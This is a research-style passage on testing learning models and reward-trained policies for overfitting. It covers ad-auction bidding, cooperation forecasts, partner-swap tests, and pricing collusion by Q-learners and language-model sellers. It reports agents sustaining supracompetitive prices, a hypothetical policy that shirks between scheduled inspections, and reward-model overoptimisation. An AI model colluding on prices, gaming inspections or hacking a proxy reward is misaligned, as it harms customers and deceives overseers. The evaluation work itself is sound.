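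This check can be more thorough with AI agents than with people. If the co-player is a program, the fitted EWA model can play against the same program. If the simulated match reaches a history the agent never reached, the experimenter can write that history into a prompt and ask the agent for its next move. Prompting with a written history works only for agents whose memory is entirely in the prompt, and an agent might respond differently to an unlikely history than to one from its own play.

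### Bids for search advertising

The best field evidence comes from auctions for the advertisements beside search results. Advertisers set a bid per click, compete whenever someone searches for a relevant term, and pay when someone clicks on their ad. An advertiser who keeps adjusting a bid is playing a repeated game, but the analyst does not know how much a click is worth to the advertiser, which is part of the payoff.

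Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, showed how to infer this value without assuming equilibrium. They assumed only that the advertiser has low regret, measured against the best fixed bid. Suppose an advertiser's bids brought 100 clicks for $100 in a week. A higher bid would have brought 150 clicks for $300, and a lower one 60 clicks for $30. If a click is worth v dollars, having no regret about the higher bid requires

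100v − 100 ≥ 150v − 300

so v is at most $4. The same comparison with the lower bid puts v at $1.75 or more. If the analyst allows $20 of regret, the range widens to between $1.25 and $4.40.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine accounts on Microsoft's Bing over one week. In a typical account, about 30% of the listings (single advertisements with their own bids) had almost no regret. The others earned up to about 40% less profit than the best fixed bid would have, which the researchers attribute to learning still in progress. But an advertiser whose value per click changed during the week, or who wanted something other than profit, would also appear to have regret.

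To predict bids, an analyst also needs a rule for how bidders change them. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, estimated one for each of several thousand Bing advertisers, using two weeks of hourly data. In their main rule, online gradient descent, the bidder moves its bid each hour in the direction that would have raised the last hour's profit:

next bid = current bid + η × (change in profit per unit increase in the bid)

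The researchers assumed that the bidder had low regret and inferred the value of a click to the bidder from that. They then chose the step size η that best fitted the bidder's past bid changes. Like EWA, the rule uses forgone payoffs, which the researchers calculated from estimates of the clicks and costs that other bids would have brought.

They ran two tests. In the first, they fitted each model to the first 90% of a bidder's active hours and predicted the last 10%. In the second, they fitted the models to bids made at night and predicted bids made during the day, using only days on which a bidder's daytime bids were clearly higher. This left 762 days from 260 bidders. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the actual bid, when the models forecast the whole test period without using any bids from that period. The test periods differed in length, so errors are comparable only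 within a column.

| Forecasting method | Last 10% of hours | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best reply to the whole history | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Best reply to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Random forest, from the last two bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Linear model, from the last two bids | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Neural network, from the last two bids | 11.7% | 22.6% |
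| Prophet, a forecasting program | 11.4% | 19.1% |

Without a shift, the machine-learning methods did about as well as gradient descent or slightly better. With the shift, gradient descent had a lower error than all four, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap was smaller when the models forecast one hour at a time and were given each actual bid before the next forecast. In that setting, the error after the shift was 8.6% for gradient descent and 9.2% for the neural network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

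Part of gradient descent's lead came from better information. After each hour of the test period, it received the estimated clicks and costs for that hour, while the machine-learning methods in the table had only their own forecasts of earlier bids. When the researchers gave the neural network similar information, its error after the shift was only slightly higher than gradient descent's. An analyst forecasting the effects of a planned change would not have this information, because the clicks and costs depend on how everyone reacts.

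The second test is also not strictly a forecast, because the researchers fitted the models to all of a bidder's nights, including those after the day they were predicting. The shift was a daily rise in bids, not a change in the auction's rules.

The two best-reply rules are noiseless versions of two special cases of EWA, fictitious play and best reply to the last round, though Noti and Syrgkanis did not test EWA itself. Both rules did badly in the first test. They switch immediately to the bid that looks best, whereas real bidders moved gradually. Rules with a term that kept the new bid close to the old one had about half the error. EWA has no such term and can imitate gradual movement only by spreading its probabilities over many bids, so an analyst who fits it to bidding data should check whether it beats a forecast that repeats the last bid. The auction study's results tables do not include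 that forecast.

The prediction error depended on the bidders' goal as well as the learning rule. When the researchers let bidders care about how prominently their advertisement appeared as well as about profit, the average error in the first test fell from 12.0% to 10.8%.

It is unclear how many of these bidders were automated tools rather than people. Nekipelov and colleagues chose accounts that changed bids up to several times an hour because these are more likely to use algorithms, but they did not observe the software. Noti and Syrgkanis kept bidders who were active for at least 100 hours and whose bids varied, but do not report what share were automated. The data in both studies also predate language-model agents.

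### Markets with known AI agents

By 2026, some agents in real markets are known to be AI. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that Walmart uses Pactum's language-model agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. All the agents ran on the same language model, Qwen3-235B, but each user chose the settings and wrote the strategy instructions for their own agent.

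Holding out some of these accounts would be a stronger test than holding out identical copies, because it would show whether estimates carry over to other users' settings. But if a user makes an agent more cautious after a loss, the record looks as if the agent learned from the loss, so an analyst needs a log of every settings change to tell the two apart. The laboratory that built the trading system also wrote the report. It treats settings, prompts and order handling as the main variables, and it has retracted three of its earlier results.

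Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) replaced people with language models in classic laboratory markets where both buyers and sellers make offers (*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*). Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than in human markets, or not at all. Decisions differed substantially between model families and between buyers and sellers, so parameters estimated from buyers may not predict sellers' decisions, even when both run on the same model. No published study seems to have scored EWA's forecasts on held-out data from known AI agents in a live market.

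### Predicting cooperation before anyone plays

The auction models forecast players' bids using those same players' earlier bids. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder attempted a harder task, predicting how often people would cooperate in a session of a prisoner's dilemma experiment without using any data from that session. They had data from 103 sessions in an earlier collection and 58 later sessions, with 2,612 participants in all. In each session, people played a series of matches with changing partners, and after each round, the match continued with a fixed probability.

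The model has six parameters. Learning affects only the first move of a match. A player becomes more likely to open with cooperation after earning a lot in matches it opened that way, and less likely after earning a lot in matches it opened with defection. This is cumulative reinforcement, or EWA with δ = 0, φ = 1 and κ = 1, applied to opening moves. After the first round, players follow a fixed rule. They almost always cooperate if both cooperated in the previous round, almost never if both defected, and about a third of the time otherwise.

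The researchers simulated whole sessions with this model and compared the cooperation rates with those in the real sessions. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of the researchers' mean squared error. The machine-learning column shows whichever method did best in each test, which favours machine learning.

| Held out of the fitting | Constant forecast | Best machine learning | Learning model |
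|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions chosen at random | 22.7 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Groups of treatments | 29.7 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Second halves of other sessions | 26.4 | 15.9 | 14.8 |

A treatment is a particular combination of payoffs and continuation probability. For the second row, the researchers divided the treatments into five groups according to how favourable they were to cooperation, and predicted each group from the other four. Every method did worse than on randomly chosen sessions, but the learning model's performance fell the least. Its lead over the best machine-learning method was not quite statistically significant in this test, but was significant for the second halves of sessions.

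Adding parameters hardly improved the predictions. Letting old experience fade, as φ does, slightly raised the error on randomly chosen sessions, and allowing two types of player lowered it only slightly. An analyst could use the same design for language models, which often seem to start the prisoner's dilemma with a strategy already in place. A fixed rule would predict play within a match, and EWA would predict the opening move. But the agent would need a record of its earlier matches to learn from them.

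The simulations also show why one long match is weak evidence. Each of 1,000 simulated groups of 14 identical learners played 10,000 matches. In one treatment, the middle 90% of groups ended with cooperation rates from 0% to 79% because of differences in early luck. Such a model predicts a range of outcomes, so an analyst has to run the real agents many times to see whether they produce the same range.

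### When structure helps

In both the auction and cooperation studies, a model built around payoffs helped most when conditions changed. Andrews and colleagues examined this pattern more closely in choices about lotteries rather than games. Their data came from 44 groups of people who had stated what guaranteed payment they would accept in place of a lottery. When the researchers fitted and tested models on the same group, two flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed two standard economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. They then fitted each model to one group and predicted another. At the 95th percentile of these tests, the better economic model's error was 2.6 times the best achievable error, compared with 6.4 times for a random forest.

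The economic models had this advantage only when the new group had faced different lotteries. Among groups that had seen the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. For AI agents, this suggests that EWA is most likely to beat a flexible model when the payoffs or co-players are new. When a new model version plays familiar games, the inputs stay the same but the responses to them differ, so EWA's structure may not help. This is an analogy from single decisions, so it still needs to be tested in repeated games.

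A model can transfer reliably and still miss most of what is predictable. Liang describes a measure called completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a naive forecast that a model achieves. If the naive forecast has an error of 0.69, the best available method 0.49 and EWA 0.63, then EWA has reduced the error by 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so its completeness is 30%. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita found roughly this level for EWA in a repeated game where players randomize in the only equilibrium. Using machine-learning models, they also found that people mentally sorted the actions into two classes and tended to switch between actions within a class. Once they added this habit to EWA, it predicted as well as the best machine-learning method.

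### A protocol for a deployed agent

An analyst could test EWA on a language-model agent that chooses an advertiser's bid from ten levels every hour. This task suits EWA better than most tasks do, because advertising platforms report what other bids would probably have earned.

1. Record the exact model version, prompt, settings and amount of history the agent sees. Treat any change in these as a new agent.
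2. Before looking at the choices, write down the payoff formula, its zero point, the parameters to estimate and the tests to run.
3. Simulate EWA bidders with δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.8 in the same auctions. If estimation cannot tell them apart, the analyst can still test the model's predictions but should not interpret δ.
4. Fit the model to some search terms and hold out others entirely. Then run copies of the agent in a simulated auction, with the deployed prompt, against ten kinds of competitor that were not in the fitting data. In some of these runs, change the value of a click as well.
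5. Freeze the parameters and compare log likelihoods on the held-out cases with those of the baselines below, after fitting the baselines to the same data.
6. Let the fitted model play whole matches against the same competitors. Compare its average bid, how often it changes its bid, and its profit with the agent's, using limits set in advance.
7. When the provider releases a new version, score the old parameters on it before re-estimating them.

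Each competitor should count as one result, however many rounds it played or copies of it were run. If EWA and a baseline were equally good, EWA would predict better than the baseline for at least nine of the ten competitors only about 1% of the time, and for at least eight about 5% of the time. The analyst should therefore choose the threshold beforehand.

| Baseline | What it means if EWA fails to beat it on new competitors |
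|---|---|
| How often the agent chose each bid in the fitting data | EWA's account of learning adds nothing to the agent's average habits |
| A high probability of repeating the last bid | EWA has captured little beyond inertia |
| Average reinforcement and weighted fictitious play | An intermediate δ is unnecessary |
| A neural network given the same history and payoffs | The agent's play may have regularities that EWA misses |

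The strongest evidence against EWA would be if it predicted worse than either of the first two baselines, because they ignore payoffs. If only the neural network predicted better, EWA would still be useful as a simple summary, especially if its completeness were high. EWA would also fail as a description of the agent if δ and φ had to change with every opponent, or if its simulated matches fell outside the limits.

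An experiment can test δ more directly by hiding the platform's reports about other bids. If the estimate of δ is close to 1, hiding them should change how the agent bids. If the agent bids as before, it was not using those reports, even if the fitted model predicts its choices well.

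## Testing whether a reward-trained policy has overfitted

Developers train a policy to earn the most reward, whereas analysts fit EWA to best predict a player's moves. A held-out test can still detect overfitting in a trained policy by measuring how much less reward the frozen policy earns on cases outside the training set than on cases in it.

Later rounds of the same match are poor held-out cases here too. The employee policy that learned to shirk between scheduled inspections does as well in round 1,000 as in round 10. The developer has to change the co-player, the payoffs or the way of measuring reward to expose the fault.

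A drop in reward doesn't prove overfitting, though, because the new case may offer less reward to any policy. When unobserved shirking earned 1 point instead of 4, the employee policy's reward fell from 3.33 points a round to 1.33, but no policy could have earned more than 2. The change in the game therefore accounts for 1.33 points of the drop, and the policy's play accounts for the other 0.67. If a game is too complicated to calculate the maximum reward, the developer can train a fresh policy on the new case and use its reward as the benchmark.

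### Swapping partners

Suppose two agents each choose left or right at the same moment. Both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A developer trains five pairs separately, changing only the random seed. Pairs A, B and C settle on left, and pairs D and E settle on right. The developer then freezes all ten agents and lets the first agent of each pair play with the second agent of every pair:

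| | Partner from A | Partner from B | Partner from C | Partner from D | Partner from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent from A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent from B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent from C** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent from D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent from E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Agents playing with their training partners (the diagonal) average 1.0, and would do so however many held-out rounds they played. Eight of the 20 off-diagonal cells contain a 1, so agents with swapped partners average 0.4. The loss from swapping partners is (1.0 − 0.4)/1.0, or 60%.

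Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced this measure as "joint policy correlation" in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of neural networks on small video games. In laser tag, an agent scores by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In the gathering game, agents collect apples and cannot tag each other. In the pathfinding game, both agents score when both reach their destinations. The table gives the two players' combined reward.

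| Game | Trained together | Swapped | Loss | Loss after training against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | None |

The loss was largest where an agent could see little of the map and its best move depended on what the other agent was doing. For the last column, Lanctot and colleagues trained each agent against a changing mixture of other policies instead of a single partner. In laser tag, this removed most of the loss, but agents earned about 7% less reward with their training partners on these two maps.

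The percentage loss alone can mislead. Two agents that choose by tossing coins score 0.5 with anyone, so their loss is zero even though they coordinate badly. The developer therefore needs the swapped score too.

The swap test can also miss overfitting by chance. If each of the five pairs is equally likely to settle on left or right, there is a one in 16 chance that all five settle on the same side. The swapped score would then be 1.0, and the agents would look robust until they met a partner that had settled on the other side. Repeating the 20 swapped matches would not reduce this risk, because they all come from the same five training runs.

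A frozen policy can avoid the loss if it adapts during the game. Suppose every agent repeats its move after the two moves match and chooses its next move by coin toss after they differ. Agents with different habits would then mismatch in two rounds on average before coordinating for good, so over 100 rounds the swapped score would be about 0.99.

### Pricing algorithms and new rivals

The most thoroughly tested case of overfitting to a co-player comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous round. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, their prices settled well above the competitive level. The programs' profit gain was 85%, on a scale where 0% is the profit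 in the one-round equilibrium and 100% is the profit from pricing as a monopoly.

Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. The researchers interpret this as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. If they are right, each seller has learned a rule for punishing price cuts, and it ought to be able to use that rule against a new competitor.

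Three studies have swapped the sellers' partners. The first two measure profit and the third measures price, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Learning after the swap | Trained together | With a new rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | On | 85% | About 20%, then a partial recovery |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Off | 70% to 87%, depending on costs | About 0% on average |
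| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Off | 67% | 13% |

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) froze the sellers' policies, which separates what a policy brings to a new market from what it relearns there. They used 20 prices and paired sellers from training runs that differed only in the random seed. On average, profits fell to the competitive level and stayed there no matter how long the frozen sellers played. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs with the original 15 prices and found an 80% loss.

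In the left-right game, agents from two pairs that had both settled on left could swap partners freely, but in the pricing game, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that sellers from pairs with the same final price did just as badly together as other swapped sellers. A seller's policy contains a reply to each of the 225 possible combinations of last prices, but as exploration fades, a pair visits only a few of them. The replies to the others are based on little experience and differ from run to run. A new rival soon leads the seller to combinations where it has to use those replies.

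Eschenbaum and colleagues also changed the rival's production costs, choosing them so that the competitive and monopoly profits stayed the same. The sellers' collusion index, the average of their profit gains, fell by 72%. This is a smaller fall than with an unfamiliar rival that had the same costs, because the seller with lower costs often earned a high profit while the other did not, which raised the average. The smaller fall therefore doesn't show that coordination survived better.

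### Limiting what a seller can see

Eschenbaum and colleagues then trained sellers that saw only their own last price, which cut the number of situations in a seller's policy from 400 to 20. Some of these sellers still learned to charge high prices, mainly when costs were high, and their profits were almost the same with a new rival as with the old one. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that the restriction forces sellers to learn simpler patterns that carry over to new rivals.

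However, this result follows almost directly from the design. A frozen seller that sees only its own last price will set the same sequence of prices from a given starting price, whoever the rival is. It cannot react badly to an unfamiliar rival, but any rival could undercut it in every round without provoking a response. The restriction prevents the seller from overfitting to the rival's moves, but also from adapting to them. It would not help in the left-right game, where an agent that always goes left ignores its partner's moves and still fails with half of its possible partners.

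### Did the sellers learn to punish?

Prices can return after a forced cut even if neither seller is punishing the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the original test and confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a seller to raise its price, its rival usually cut its own price and then restored it, just as it did after a forced cut. In 89% of pairs, play returned to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 possible situations, so these pairs would have returned to it after any disturbance.

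They also calculated the most profitable plan against each seller's frozen partner, allowing for all of the partner's reactions. This plan would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, and by 10.4% for five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable. The sellers therefore earned less than they could have even against the partners they trained with. This shortfall is incomplete learning rather than overfitting, and swapping partners would not have revealed it.

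*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes how economists distinguish "genuine" collusion, which rewards and punishments sustain, from "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms merely fail to discover that undercutting would pay. The trained sellers are a mixed case by this standard, since their reactions make a brief price cut unprofitable but leave a better plan available. High prices hurt customers in both cases, but the distinction affects whether we should expect the same algorithm to keep prices high against a new competitor.

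Continued learning can partly make up for the skill's failure to transfer. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new rivals and left learning on, the sellers settled again in less than a tenth of the original training time, at somewhat lower profits. The training before deployment therefore still helped. But the sellers needed tens of thousands of rounds to settle again, and at one price change an hour, 20,000 rounds would take more than two years.

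*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) takes the more optimistic view that training through self-play produces strategies that generalise well across opponents. Calvano and colleagues' distinction between board games and pricing helps to explain the disagreement. In a board game where one side's gain is the other's loss, almost everything a program learns in self-play remains useful against a new opponent. But keeping prices high requires coordination, and different pairs can coordinate in different ways. For Q-learners in this market, the three swapping studies are strong evidence against the optimistic view.

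It is less clear how far this applies to real sellers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used for pricing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that algorithms with neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning in some runs. Faster learning would shorten the recovery after a change of rival, but it does not show that the frozen policy would transfer better.

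### Sellers that run on language models

A language model that sets prices usually has not been trained on the pricing game, so it has no training partner to overfit to. It may still do better with copies of itself, which tend to read the same history the same way. An experimenter can test this by pairing it with a different model.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, did this with sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They told most of the sellers to pursue long-run profit, and compared prices with the competitive level:

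| Pair of sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| A patient model and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a frozen Q-learner | 2% |

The larger and smaller models reached high prices together, though more slowly than two copies of the same model did. Both were based on the same model, so this is weak evidence that the behaviour would occur with an unfamiliar opponent. It almost disappeared against the frozen Q-learner, which could not learn that the language model would have matched a higher price.

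Lee (2026) mixed models from four providers in markets with four sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. When the same model ran every seller, Claude markets captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Across all mixed markets, collusion was not significantly lower than in the uniform ones. It was lower when all four sellers ran different models, and two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling.

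So language models did not show the general collapse that Q-learners did. One plausible reason is that Lee's sellers could adapt to a stranger during the match by reading the last 20 rounds and their own notes, whereas the frozen Q-learners reacted only to the last round. Lee did not test this explanation. Lee used the cheapest model from each provider at the minimum reasoning setting, so stronger models might behave differently.

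Lee's results also show why a tester should record each agent's own reward. In mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which charged slightly lower prices. A market average would hide this difference in earnings, as would the combined reward that Lanctot and colleagues used.

The software around a model can affect its behaviour as much as the rival does. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Language models that set a price every round, using the full record of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. When the models instead issued a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, using a summary of their own profits, prices moved towards the competitive level. A developer who tests an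 agent with one set-up and deploys it with the other has therefore tested a different policy from the one deployed.

### Unfamiliar co-players in richer games

Swapping partners between training runs is a weak test if runs of the same training method all arrive at the same habit, a problem that came up earlier with the cooking game. Melting Pot, a set of tests, instead supplied its own co-players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 test scenarios, which the researchers built quickly with the help of reinforcement learning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know each game's rules and surroundings, so a scenario tests how they deal with a new social situation.

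The Concordia contest applied the same idea to language-model agents in 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The games took place in ordinary language and included haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and co-players.

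Each agent played in "resident" scenarios, where most of the group were copies of it and a few were strangers, and in "visitor" scenarios, where it joined a group of strangers. The difference matters for an agent with a fixed habit, such as always going left. It does well among copies of itself, even if it cannot adapt, but fails as a visitor to a group that goes right.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible result in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five of the 25 teams' agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Several entrants said their agents had scored much higher during development, which Smith and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting.

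The fall in the entrants' scores on the final scenarios is only a possible sign of overfitting, because those scenarios may also have been harder. Some of them included co-players that the organisers had deliberately made uncooperative. Running the baseline agent on both the earlier and final scenarios would help separate the two explanations. If its score fell as much as the entrants' scores did, harder scenarios would probably explain the drop.

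Any overfitting in the contest also came from people rather than from reinforcement learning. All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, with fixed weights, and entrants could change only the code around it. They could test a version on the public scenarios and revise it based on the score, much as the designers of self-tuning EWA could with their seven games. The contest therefore doesn't show how well a language model trained by reinforcement learning in games would play with partners it hadn't trained with. A developer could test this by training the same model several times with different seeds, freezing the weights and pairing models from different runs.

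### When the reward measure is wrong

In the pricing studies, the reward was exactly what the sellers were supposed to earn. Developers who train language models often can't measure what they want so directly. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the policy to raise the reward model's score, which is a proxy for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the point beyond which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

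*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an artificial setting in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overfitting in 2023. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. A smaller reward model learns to imitate it, and the policy trains on the smaller model's score. The gold model then scores the policy. As training continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

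The simplest version of this needs no training. A system draws several answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Drawing more answers moves its output further from that of the original policy. If K measures this distance, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the true reward as

true reward = d₀ + d₁·√K − d₂·K

where d₀ is the reward at the start and d₁ and d₂ depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at K = (d₁/2d₂)² and is back at its starting level at four times that distance. With made-up values of d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.25, the gain over the starting reward goes like this:

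| Distance K | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |

The proxy score keeps rising across the whole table, so a developer who saw only the proxy would have no reason to stop at K = 4.

Testing on held-out prompts won't reveal that a policy has overfitted to a reward model if the same reward model scores those prompts. Suppose the reward model gives longer answers higher scores than people would. The policy will learn to write long answers to new prompts as well as old ones, so it will score well on both.

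*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that overoptimisation can begin before training has made one full pass through the data, so memorising repeated examples cannot fully explain it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports the same pattern in a method that trains directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Policies trained this way therefore still need an independent check.

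The gold model is an independent check only if it doesn't share the proxy's errors. If both score long answers too highly, both scores will rise while people become less satisfied. The gold model also stops being independent once a developer uses it to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, because the chosen version may score highest as a result of the gold model's faults. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. In a game, the equivalent is to measure the outcome directly, such as the work an employee completed.

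### Which of EWA's safeguards apply to a policy

Some of the precautions Camerer and colleagues took apply to a policy almost unchanged. Others require holding out something different, and a few have no close equivalent.

| Safeguard for EWA | Does it carry over? | Version for a reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the parameters before the test | Yes | Freeze the weights, and keep the prompt, memory and software the same |
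| Hold out a whole game | Yes | Change the payoffs, and compare with a fresh policy trained on them |
| Promise to analyse fresh data | Yes | Have someone else write scenarios that the developer has not seen |
| Hold out later rounds | With a new held-out unit | Hold out co-players, including some from other training methods |
| Hold out subjects | With a new held-out unit | Swap partners between separate training runs |
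| Score the held-out cases | With a new measure | Use a reward measure that played no part in training or selection |
| Penalise extra parameters, or estimate only one | No close counterpart | Limit what the policy can see or how far training can move it |
| Recover known parameters from simulated players | No close counterpart | Plant a known behaviour and check that the test finds it |

An analyst's model with only one free parameter has little room to fit accidents of the data, but even a very simple policy can overfit to the partner it was trained with. "Always go left" is about as simple as a policy can be, and it still lost half of its reward when the partners changed.

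The usual penalty for extra parameters does not apply to a reward-trained policy either. It weighs each parameter against the improvement in fit to a fixed set of choices, but a policy in training generates its own data and has no such set to fit. Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting policy. This can limit overoptimisation, but the developer still needs a held-out test to set the size of the penalty, since too small a penalty may allow too much movement and too large a one may prevent useful learning.

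Parameter recovery has no direct equivalent here because a trained policy has no true parameter values to recover. A developer can still check that a test detects what it is meant to detect by running it on policies whose behaviour is already known. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two pricing policies by hand that punished undercutting, using the same 225 situations as the trained sellers. When a scripted rival cut its price, one policy punished it until it stopped and the other kept punishing it indefinitely. The format of the trained sellers' policies therefore did not explain their lack of a clear punishment rule. A developer who tests for overfitting could likewise include the employee policy that memorised an inspection schedule, because a test that this policy passes is too easy.
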